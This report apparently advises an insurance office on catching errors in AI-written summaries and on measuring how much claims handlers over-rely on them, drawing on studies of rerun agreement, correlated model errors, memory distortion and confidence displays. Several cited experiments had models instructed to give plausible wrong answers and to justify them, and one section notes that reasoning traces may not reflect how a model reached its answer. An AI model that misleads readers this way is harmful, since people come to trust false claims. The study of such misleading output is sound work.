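Users can make a summarizer's output much more repeatable by setting the temperature to 0 or by fixing the seed, a number that determines the software's random draws. If the output in the hypothetical case were perfectly repeatable, all 10,000 claims would appear in all five reruns, including the 1,000 errors, so full agreement would leave confidence in a claim at 90%. An error that might have changed on the next run would recur, and users would lose the disagreement that could have warned them about it.

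These settings do not always produce identical text, as Thinking Machines found at temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random draws, not the server's arithmetic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models in 12 configurations and found that the output could change with the batch size, the number of GPUs (the chips that run the model) and the GPU version. Reasoning models varied most, because a tiny rounding difference early on can change the later steps.

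Developers are removing this variation too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes changes to SGLang, a program for running models on servers, that made two training runs produce identical results.

Variation between runs at temperature 0 is a poor test of accuracy. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical differences significantly affected tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but had a negligible effect on those with probabilities near 0 or 1. If a model gives 99% probability to the wrong date, these differences will almost never change the date it outputs.

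An office can use different temperatures to generate the summary and the texts it is compared with. Manakul and colleagues generated the main text at temperature 0 and the comparison texts at temperature 1, and Farquhar and colleagues used 0.1 and 1. Repeatable output is still useful when someone needs to reproduce a faulty summary or compare two versions of the tool. But higher temperatures don't always make disagreement more informative. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, a detector that combined disagreement with token probabilities worked best at temperature 0.5 on one set of questions and at 1.2 on another.

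### Agreement between different models

A second model can catch errors that the first one always repeats, provided it does not make the same errors. In the hypothetical case, suppose a second model confirms 80% of the correct claims that appeared in all five reruns. If it also confirms 10% of the systematic errors, confidence in the claims that pass both tests rises from 94.7% to about 99.3%. If it confirms half of the systematic errors, confidence rises only to 96.6%, and if it confirms 80% of them, confidence stays at 94.7%.

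Estimates of how often models share errors differ widely. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error every time, and found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made that error on only 9.6% of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

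These results are compatible because they measure different things. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model answered correctly, and their questions had no list of wrong options to choose from. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. A figure like Tan and colleagues' is more useful for deciding whether to add a second model, because it shows how many of the existing tool's errors would get past both models.

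Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when the models came from different companies. Ding found signs of the same problem in newer models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 14 of the same questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as their general preferences for certain options would predict. Using a second summarizer from another company therefore does not guarantee an independent opinion.

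Agreement between different models does not necessarily show that an answer is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to pick it.

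*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, notes that if there is a share β of questions that every model gets wrong, no method of choosing between their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. For one set of difficult questions, β was close to zero in multiple-choice form but not when models had to write their own answers. Summaries are also free text, so there will probably be some that every model in a group gets wrong.

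### A cross-platform check of news summaries

The second model can also check the first one's claims against evidence instead of writing its own summary. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that does this. Qwen-Plus extracts up to ten claims from a news summary. For each claim, the system collects the first 2,000 characters of the article, three Wikipedia introductions and five web search results. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat then each rate how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If the average rating exceeds 0.5, Qwen-Plus corrects the claim and changes as little else as possible.

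Xie and Ni tested the system on 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a small planted error, such as a changed name or date. Correction raised the average factuality score from 81 to 82. The system usefully left the 43 accurate summaries alone, but the score for the faulty ones rose only from 67 to 69, so most of the planted errors evidently remained.

Even this small gain is uncertain, since Qwen-Plus both made the corrections and gave the factuality scores. Xie and Ni also report that their system scored 22 points higher than an earlier correction method, but they took that method's score of 60 from another paper. Their own summaries scored 81 without any correction, so the two sets of scores are probably not comparable. When they replaced Qwen-Plus with a Llama model, the system made no edits, yet its results on the remaining measures were within two points of the original's.

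Three people also rated 50 summaries before and after correction, without knowing which was which. Average factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. This rise is hard to explain if the system changed only a small fraction of the summaries. If it changed one in ten, those summaries would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points, when the largest possible gain is 4.

The design would also need changes for an insurance office. The first 2,000 characters would cover only about a page of a ninety-page medical file, and Wikipedia would have no information about the claimant's knee. Web evidence could do harm by supporting a statement that is true but absent from the document. Because the system starts from the summary's claims, it also cannot find omissions.

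### When disagreement is useful

Disagreement between runs is more useful for finding errors than agreement is for ruling them out. In the hypothetical case, 2,395 of the 10,000 claims are missing from at least one rerun, and about 25% of those are wrong, compared with 10% of all claims. A person who checked only these claims against the source would find 595 of the 1,000 errors, while checking the same number of claims at random would find about 240.

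Even so, three quarters of the claims that this method flags are right, and many may differ between runs only in wording or detail. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and others only to 1998. Their software treated these as different meanings and wrongly reported a likely error. Reruns may also cover different subjects. When Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 regenerate sentences from biographies, it might describe a person's family in one version and their profession in the next. They therefore turned each claim into a question and compared new answers to that question. An office could do the same with questions such as "When did the leak begin?", giving the model the letter each time.

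Matching that is too loose causes the opposite problem. *From Tokens to Semantics* includes a wrong answer that differs from the right one only in giving 2021 instead of 2022. Software that compares summaries should therefore match names, numbers, dates, negatives and words such as "possible" more strictly than the rest of the text. Different dates for the same event are worth knowing about because either at least one is wrong or the source itself contains both.

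Agreement can also show when to stop rerunning the model. In Ding's data, stopping once the answers reached a consensus took 60% fewer runs on average than always doing 50, with the same error rate.

Differences in emphasis need more judgement because the summaries don't contradict each other. If only some summaries of a surveyor's report mention a crack in a supporting wall, the difference matters to the handler, but it probably doesn't if only some call the house "semi-detached". Software can find both differences, but someone who knows what the handler needs has to decide which is an omission.

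## How to measure readers' reliance, and what faulty summaries do to them

A faulty summary does harm only if someone relies on it, so the insurance office needs to study its readers as well as its summarizer. The easiest way is to ask people how much they trust the tool, but that may not match how much they rely on it. The office can also record how confident people are in particular summaries, which ones they accept, whether a summary changes their minds, and how often they open the source. Each measure is incomplete, so the office will probably need more than one.

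### Trust questionnaires

On a trust questionnaire, people typically rate how far they agree with statements such as "I can depend on this tool". The questionnaire is easy to repeat, and a sudden drop in scores after an update is worth investigating. But an average score of 5.5 out of 7 doesn't show whether people trust the tool too much, because that also depends on how often it is right.

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 publications on matching trust to a system's abilities. The review left out studies that only tested whether an explanation raised trust, since nobody can judge whether a rise is appropriate without knowing how good the system is. In the studies it included, the way researchers measured calibration often limited what the results could show. All the studies took place online or in a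 laboratory, so they offer little evidence about trust in a tool that people use at work for months.

Questionnaires are also usually about the tool as a whole. A claims handler who gives the summarizer 6 out of 7 may be thinking of its summaries of the letters she reads every day. The office should ask separately about letters, surveyors' reports and medical files, though some people will give the same answer for all three.

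### Confidence in particular summaries

A more precise question is "How likely is it that this summary has no serious errors?" The office can ask readers this about individual summaries and compare their answers with what its checkers find.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) used this kind of question to define two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. The discrimination gap is how much better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than people's confidence does. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no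 more accurate. Longer summaries could have a similar effect, so if readers' confidence rises when an office tests a more detailed format, that does not show the summaries are better.

Most summarizers don't report confidence, but the office can compare its readers' confidence with the error rates its checkers have measured. Suppose three handlers each see the month's 1,000 summaries, and 98% of the summaries of short documents are sound, compared with 70% for long documents. The table shows how many percentage points each handler's confidence is above or below the true figure. It also gives the AUROC for telling sound summaries from faulty ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and ties count as half.

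| Handler's confidence | All documents | Short documents | Long documents | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.4% in every summary | 0 | −5.6 | +22.4 | 0.50 |
| 93.4% for short documents, 88.4% for long | 0 | −4.6 | +18.4 | 0.82 |
| 98% for short documents, 70% for long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |

All three handlers are perfectly calibrated on average, because any errors on short and long documents cancel. The handler who is 92.4% confident in every summary cannot tell sound ones from faulty ones at all. Lowering confidence by five points for long documents gives the same AUROC as lowering it by the correct 28, because AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the summaries. But the handler who lowers hers by five points still overestimates summaries of long documents by 18.4 points.

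The average and the AUROC would therefore not reveal her mistake, which appears only when the office calculates the gap for each kind of document. Even the best-informed of these handlers can't tell which summaries of long documents are faulty, only that three in ten are, so she gives them all the same score and has an AUROC of 0.50 within the long documents.

Asking readers how sure they are of a summary may also make them read more carefully than usual, and their answers may not match what they do when they are busy.

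### Accepting summaries and changing one's mind

The office can observe people's reliance by recording which summaries they accept, but it needs separate figures for sound and faulty ones. Of the month's 1,000 summaries, 924 are sound and 76 are faulty. A handler who accepts 95% of the sound summaries and 80% of the faulty ones lets through about 61 faulty summaries. She accepts about 939 in total, which looks reasonable without the separate figures because it is close to the number of sound summaries.

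These figures also need to be separate for each kind of document. With the reading times assumed earlier, the best policy was to read every long document and no short ones, which takes 100 hours and lets through 16 of the 76 faults, an over-reliance rate of 21%. A handler who read a random 79% of all documents would have about the same overall rate, but she would spend about 110 hours, and most of the faults she missed would be in long documents. The better policy has an over-reliance rate of 0% on long documents and 100% on short ones. The 100% is not a problem, because reading the short documents would take more time than it saved.

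Readers sometimes accept summaries they don't believe. Some click "approve" because the software won't let them continue otherwise, and some notice an error and correct it in their own notes without reporting it. The claim decision is better evidence of reliance, if the office can trace it to the content of the summary.

Another approach is to ask people for a decision before and after they see the AI's output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned these pairs of decisions into two measures:

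- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which people kept their own answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Ideally, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both 100%. Suppose handlers switch to the AI's answer in 30 of 40 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and in 12 of 20 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Their relative AI reliance is 75%, and their relative self-reliance is 40% because they kept their correct answer in only 8 of those 20 cases. The overall switching rate of 70% would not show that they give up most of their correct answers when the AI contradicts them.

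The two measures leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to resolve. They also require a first answer, which someone who reads only the summary doesn't have. The office could still use them to test the staff who review summaries. A reviewer would read a policy, record whether it covers the leak, read the summary and then answer again. For everyone else, a fairer test is to randomly give some handlers a sound summary and others a faulty version of it, then compare their decisions.

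### Planting known errors

The office cannot calculate how often people accept faulty summaries until it knows which ones are faulty. About 16 of each month's 800 summaries of short documents contain a serious error, but finding them all would take 40 hours of reading. Inserting errors deliberately and seeing who notices is much quicker.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) used a similar method with a video assistant. People answered questions about videos with help from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In one condition, the researchers instructed the model to give wrong but believable answers in the third round. When the assistant was helpful, it improved accuracy most for people who had not watched the relevant video. Those people are also the least able to notice when it is wrong, and anyone who reads a summary instead of the source is in the same position.

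If the office planted an error in one in every 100 summaries of short documents, the fault rate would rise only from 2% to about 3%, so staff would probably not become much more alert. At eight planted errors a month, it would take two and a half months to reach 20. If staff accepted 16 of the 20, the estimated acceptance rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 92%. This is enough to show that most such errors get through, but not to compare one handler with another.

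The planted errors should resemble those that checkers have already found, including omissions. If the office plants only obvious errors, such as misspelt names and impossible dates, it will overestimate how carefully its staff read. It should also tell staff that it runs these tests, and replace each altered summary before anyone acts on it.

### What people say about checking, and what they do

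Surveys suggest that most people who use AI check its work. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Seventy per cent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers to an open-ended question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did.

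However, people mean different things by checking. Only 25% mentioned comparing the output with other sources. Some of the rest may have done so without mentioning it, but others described looking for poor grammar, the wrong tone or an answer to a different question. Those checks would not reveal that a fluent summary had left out a flood exclusion. Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, and Kelley and colleagues point out that these people may miss errors that are hard to spot.

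The reasons people gave for not checking resemble those that automation researchers have proposed. One person used AI to be quick and saw checking as "an extra step". Another had checked at first but had "become more trusting" after long use. This is only one person's account, but it might be how complacency feels as it begins.

Records of behaviour show much less checking. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 46% of Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results did not trust them. Yet when Pew analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March of that year, people clicked on a link inside the AI summary in only about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 61% of participants never opened a source.

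The survey and browsing figures can both be true. If 75% of people each checked one summary in fifty, those people could truthfully say they check at least sometimes, but people overall would check only 1.5% of summaries. The office should therefore ask "How many of the last ten summaries did you compare with the document?" rather than "Do you check?"

Pew's comparison of pages with and without a summary may also exaggerate the summary's effect, because Google shows summaries for some kinds of question more than others. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* provides better evidence that summaries replace their sources. In its randomised field experiment on a video platform, summaries that gave the facts of a video reduced the number of people who watched it. Summaries are often meant to save people from opening the source, so a drop in views isn't a problem in itself,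 but it becomes one if people stop opening documents that the tool summarises badly.

The office's document system can probably log how often handlers open each source and for how long. A handler who opens a ninety-page medical file for forty seconds has not checked the summary, although she may have looked up a date. The log will miss anyone who reads a printed copy or phones the surveyor. The log is most useful when split by kind of document. If handlers open 10% of the letters and 10% of the medical files, they are not adjusting their checking to the risk.

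### When a summary contradicts what someone saw

People who already know the source can still miss a summary's errors. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested this with a simple traffic accident, and many participants adopted the summary's version of it.

The researchers used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car reaches a junction and hits a pedestrian. The only meaningful difference was that one junction had a stop sign and the other a yield (give way) sign. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words, five times per model for each clip. All 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 errors, and 19 left out the collision. On average, they omitted 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of the summaries added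 things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles. One stated that the pedestrian had not entered the road.

Because the two clips were almost identical, this is closer to one test repeated 20 times than to 20 separate tests. It shows that an important omission can recur across runs and even across two companies' models, but not how often AI summaries of video omit the main event. In *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025), people rated AI summaries of 120 clips. Of these summaries, 64% included everything legally relevant and 55% had no factual errors. These results are much better, though still poor for evidence in a dispute.

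In the second part of the study, 328 adults watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. The researchers had edited AI-written summaries so that some named the right road sign and others the wrong one. Participants then answered 12 two-option questions about the clip. Of those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. They still remembered some of the clip, since 96.6% recalled whether it was day or night.

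The 44.8% result is not clearly worse than a coin toss, though SmarterArticles describes it that way. If half of the participants read a misleading summary, the 95% interval is about 37% to 52%, which includes 50%. The 39-point gap between the groups is far too large to be chance. But part of it may come from accurate summaries reminding people of a sign they had barely noticed, because the published comparison is with readers of accurate summaries, not with people who read no summary.

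A wrong answer does not prove that the summary replaced a memory, either. Some participants may never have noticed the sign, and others may have remembered it but assumed the summary was right. In 1985, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza made this objection to similar experiments. The objection matters for theories of memory, but much less for the insurance office, where the wrong sign would end up in the claim file regardless.

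Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that the effect did not depend on whether the researchers told participants that a person or an AI had written the summary. Participants' trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either, so a trust questionnaire would not have identified who was likely to be misled.

The psychologists Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns found the same effect in 1978. They showed people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian, then gave some of them misleading information about whether a sign in the slides was a stop sign or a yield sign. Across experiments with 1,242 participants, the misleading information made later recognition less accurate, and it had a larger effect when given just before the test than when given immediately after the slides. Sim and colleagues gave people the summary a day or two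 after the clip and just before the test, so their result may be close to the largest effect a single false detail can have.

The experiment tested a swapped detail, not an omission, so it leaves open whether a summary that never mentions the collision would make people less sure they had seen one. Some evidence suggests that misleading text can weaken true memories as well as add false ones. A team at the MIT Media Lab gave 180 people information to read, then had some of them read a misleading AI summary or talk to a misleading chatbot. These participants retained less of the true information and were less confident in what they remembered, according to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it*. The lab also found that false details in a conversation caused more false memories than the same kind of misinformation in ordinary text. An office that lets handlers ask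 a chatbot questions about a file should therefore test the chatbot separately from the summaries.

These findings matter most for people who review a summary from memory. Suppose a surveyor inspects a house, and two weeks later her office asks her to approve an AI summary of her report. If the summary places a crack in the wrong wall, she may well approve it, and her approval will make the error look confirmed. She should compare the summary with her original notes or, if she can't, write down the main facts she remembers before reading it.

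Readers can learn less from a summary than from its source, even when the summary is accurate. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments in which more than 10,000 people learned about subjects such as gardening and health from a chatbot or a web search. The chatbot users learned faster but later gave fewer concrete facts, and other people judged their advice less informative. A handler who had read only a summary might make the right decision but be unable to explain it to the policyholder, and none of the measures of acceptance or confidence would detect this.

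### When a summary changes the tone

A summary can mislead readers even when all its facts are correct. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that AI summaries of product reviews and interviews changed the tone of the original in about 26.5% of cases, for example by making a mixed review sound favourable. To test whether this affected buying decisions, they had 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. Those who read a positive summary said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for those who read the original review.

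This comparison used atypical summaries. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*, participants chose between two makers of the same household product, such as an electric kettle, and one of the two had a summary more positive than its original review. People were also willing to pay 4.5% more for that product. If the AI changes the tone of only 26.5% of texts, always for the better, and its other summaries have no effect, purchases would rise by an average of about 8 points (0.265 × 31.4) rather than 31. Some of the changes presumably make products sound worse, which would reduce the average further.

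News coverage of the study also highlighted a hallucination rate of 60%, which Live Science connects to questions about the reviews. In the paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa and colleagues, 2025), the figure comes from a different task, in which models judged whether descriptions of news events were true. They were wrong on about 60% of questions about events that happened after their training data ended. They had no document to consult, so the figure does not measure how often a summary of a review, or of a surveyor's report, contains an error.

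The experiment compared summaries with original reviews and had no group that read summaries by people, so it cannot show that AI authorship made any difference to buying. A person's summary that left out the complaints would probably increase sales too. The most similar risk for the insurance office is a summary that makes a surveyor's cautious report sound reassuring. Checkers who look up one claim at a time could easily miss this, so they should also ask whether the summary as a whole would lead to a different decision from the report.

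### Where the summary appears

A summary's influence depends partly on whether people read it before or after its source. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants first saw the product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews, in either order. After each step, they rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The researchers had reversed the tone of some real Amazon summaries, so the summary and the reviews sometimes conflicted.

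People's opinions moved towards the AI summary, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. The summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence whether people read them first or second. Only the reviews could displace an opinion people had formed from what they read first. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews overall.

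Participants also consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even when the summary had affected their judgement more. They evidently did not notice how much it had influenced them. If handlers say they "only glance at" the summary before reading the file, the office should not assume that the summary has little effect.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested the placement of AI summaries on a single page. They showed 2,004 people imitation search results on debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms, placed at the top or in the middle. The table gives the differences in standard deviations. A positive figure means a more favourable view, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

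| | Benefits summary, compared with none | Harms summary, compared with none | Benefits summary, top compared with middle | Harms summary, top compared with middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25* | −0.27* | +0.10 | −0.17* |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 | −0.21* | +0.08 | −0.11 |
| Support for a policy | +0.04 | −0.23* | −0.02 | −0.07 |

Including a summary mattered more than where it was placed. Moving it from the middle to the top had a small effect on attitudes and no clear effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. On several measures, summaries also had more influence on people who trusted AI more. In the memory experiment, trust made no difference, so a trust survey may or may not identify the office's most easily influenced readers.

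Neither placement experiment included human-written summaries. People often give too much weight to whatever they read first, so a colleague's note at the top of a file would probably have a similar effect. The office could test this by putting the same text at the top of several files, with an AI label on some and a colleague's name on others.

In the product experiment, reading the source first weakened the summary's influence on shoppers, but in the road-sign experiment, people who had watched the accident first still adopted the summary's error. The delay may explain much of the difference. The shoppers had read the reviews moments earlier and had just recorded an opinion, while the witnesses had to remember a small detail from a day or two before. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that a reviewer should read the document first, write down her conclusions and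 then read the summary straight away. A handler who uses the summary instead of reading the file will see the summary first wherever it appears on the page.

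## What to show readers beside the summary

Most handlers will read the summary instead of the document, so they can catch an error only if something else on the screen points to it. The office could add source passages, a confidence score, cautious wording, coloured marks, the model's reasoning, a second summary or a warning. Several of these raise trust more than they help people find errors. When some summaries are less accurate than others, an addition is useful only if it looks different beside a faulty summary than beside a sound one.

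### Source passages, full text and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check an AI's work. They gave 162 people answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had told the AI to produce plausible errors. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the AI's answer, as picked by an ordinary search program. The third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

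| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement (seconds) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. With 30% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted is (share accepted − share judged correctly + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. Readers of explanations accepted nearly every right answer, which made up for accepting most of the wrong ones. They also trusted the AI more.

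The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, while participants had read that a different AI would check it, which gave the explanations an unfair advantage. A model free to disagree would probably mislead people less, but many products produce explanations in much the same way, by asking a model to support what it has already written.

By the same arithmetic, people who saw passages rejected about 16% of right answers, compared with 9% for people who saw the full article. Passages also seemed to work less well for answers that drew on several parts of the article, though that difference could be chance. Suppose a surveyor's report calls a crack cosmetic on page 4 but structural on page 31, and the summary calls it cosmetic. A search for "cosmetic" will find page 4 and appear to confirm the error.

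The office could also reveal some omissions by searching for information its handlers always need, such as policy exclusions, and showing those passages whether or not the summary mentions them.

The full text contains everything a reader needs to check a summary, but she has to find the relevant passage first. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), paid workers marked errors in short texts by comparing them with longer descriptions. When experts reviewed a sample of the marks, slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. The researchers suspected that workers had marked whatever they could not quickly find in the descriptions. Showing the relevant passage beside the summary, with a link that opens the full text at the right page, would let the reader check the summary quickly and see the surrounding context.

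### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help people a great deal, but nearly all of the benefit can disappear if the score is bad. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, answering each one alone and then again after seeing advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for half of the puzzles and came with a label of high, medium or low confidence.

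Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers when right advice had a high label and wrong advice had a low one, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. People were more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice if the advice had a high label, and much more likely to reject right advice if it had a low one.

The 20-point gain is probably close to the most that a label can achieve. Fregosi and colleagues call the accurate labels well calibrated, but each one also revealed whether that particular piece of advice was right. A calibrated label of "70% likely to be sound" on every summary of a long document would not show which summaries were sound. The experiment also used different puzzles for accurate and misleading labels, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

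The office could show the error rates its checkers have measured, with a label such as "30 of the last 100 summaries of long documents had a serious error". The label takes a few seconds to read and reports long documents separately from short ones. It is safer than showing the model's own confidence percentage, since models are often overconfident.

### Wording that expresses doubt

A tool can also express uncertainty in its sentences. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants answered without AI. The rest saw answers from a fictional search engine that was right half the time. In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and in another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but".

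First-person hedges reduced participants' agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised their accuracy from 64% to 73%. They also made people less willing to use the system. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People with no AI got 74% correct, about the same as those who saw first-person hedges, and took less time than people who saw the AI's answers without hedges.

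The hedges appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so people could not have used them to tell which answers to reject. In the first-person group, accuracy was about the same on hedged answers (76%) as on unhedged ones (74%). The hedges may just have made people warier of the whole system. That was sensible, because the system was wrong half the time and people could search the internet instead. General wariness would help much less with a summarizer whose summaries are 92.4% sound.

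Models don't reliably hedge their errors, which makes their hedges less useful. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If the office's summarizer hedged at those rates, about 121 of its 1,000 monthly summaries would contain a hedge, and 19 of those would be faulty. The other 57 faulty summaries would contain no hedge.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much the placement of hedges matters. When the researchers hedged exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, people accepted 34% of those turns instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When the system hedged according to its own estimate of uncertainty, only 69% of the hedges fell on errors. People accepted fewer of the errors it hedged (41%, down from 57%), but also fewer of the correct turns it hedged (49%,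 down from 87%). They accepted more of the errors it failed to hedge (62%, up from 56%). The overall effects of the system's own hedges were not statistically significant, but this increase suggests that readers may take a missing hedge as reassurance.

Hedges in a summary can also be ambiguous, because the source may contain hedges too. If a summary reads "the crack may be structural", the handler cannot tell whether the surveyor was unsure or the tool added the doubt. The tool's uncertainty should therefore appear in a note separate from the summary.

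### Coloured marks

Colour can direct attention to part of a summary, but its value depends on what it represents. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, and four of the answers were correct. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, and another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. A third saw red shading on words that the model had given a low probability, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

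None of the displays improved accuracy. The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram reduced how often people opened a link, from 56% of questions to 32%, perhaps because they thought it made checking unnecessary.

A word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may assign similar probabilities to "crack" and "fracture", though the choice makes no difference to the handler, and a high probability to a wrong date. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring phrases instead of words, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. Errors that recur in every sample get the lowest uncertainty scores, so they are the most likely to be left unhighlighted.

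Marks that show how closely the output matches its source are more promising. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, built a tool that searches the source documents for each quotation in an AI's answer. It underlines a close match in green, a partial match in yellow and a weak match in red, and clicking the quotation opens the source at that point. The tool marked 84 of 1,340 quotations yellow or red, and 79 of those were wrong. The researchers did not review the green ones, so the number of errors the tool missed is unknown.

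It is less clear whether the colours made people check more. The 26 participants, all creative professionals, hovered over citations about 21 times each with the coloured version and 3 times with the plain one. But 95% of the hovers in the coloured version were over the underlines, which the plain version did not have. With the colours, hovers over the numbered citations, which both versions had, fell to about one per person. People hovered more over each doubtful quotation than over each green one. Their trust rose, but the number of sources they opened did not rise significantly.

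An insurance office could use the same method to check names, dates, sums of money and quotations in the summary of a letter. If the summary included the date "3 March", a program would look for it in the letter, mark it green if it was there and flag it if it was missing. Checking the marks would take the reader almost no time when everything matched. However, a green mark shows only that the words occur in the letter. If the letter gives 3 March as the date of the plumber's visit and the summary gives it as the date of the leak, the program will still mark it green.

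### Reasoning traces and arguments against

Some products show a reasoning model's intermediate steps (its reasoning trace) or a summary of them, but the trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten problems like those on a law school admission test, with help from models that got five of them right. People who saw only the AI's answer solved 6.2 problems on average, and those who also saw a summary of its reasoning solved 6.1, though the summary raised their trust. People who saw the full trace solved only 5.5, but they used a different model and had to press a button to see its answer, so the trace itself may not have caused the lower score. All three groups believed they had solved about eight.

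A display can also present the case against an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared this with other explanations, using science and mathematics problems too hard for most participants to solve. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The second column of figures below can be calculated from the other two.

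| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People were least likely to accept wrong answers when shown the two-sided version, which matters most if missing an error is worse than making an unnecessary check. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this version truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their evidence doesn't fully support that. Full traces produced the same overall accuracy, and with about 200 judgements in each group, a gain of under seven points over showing nothing could be chance.

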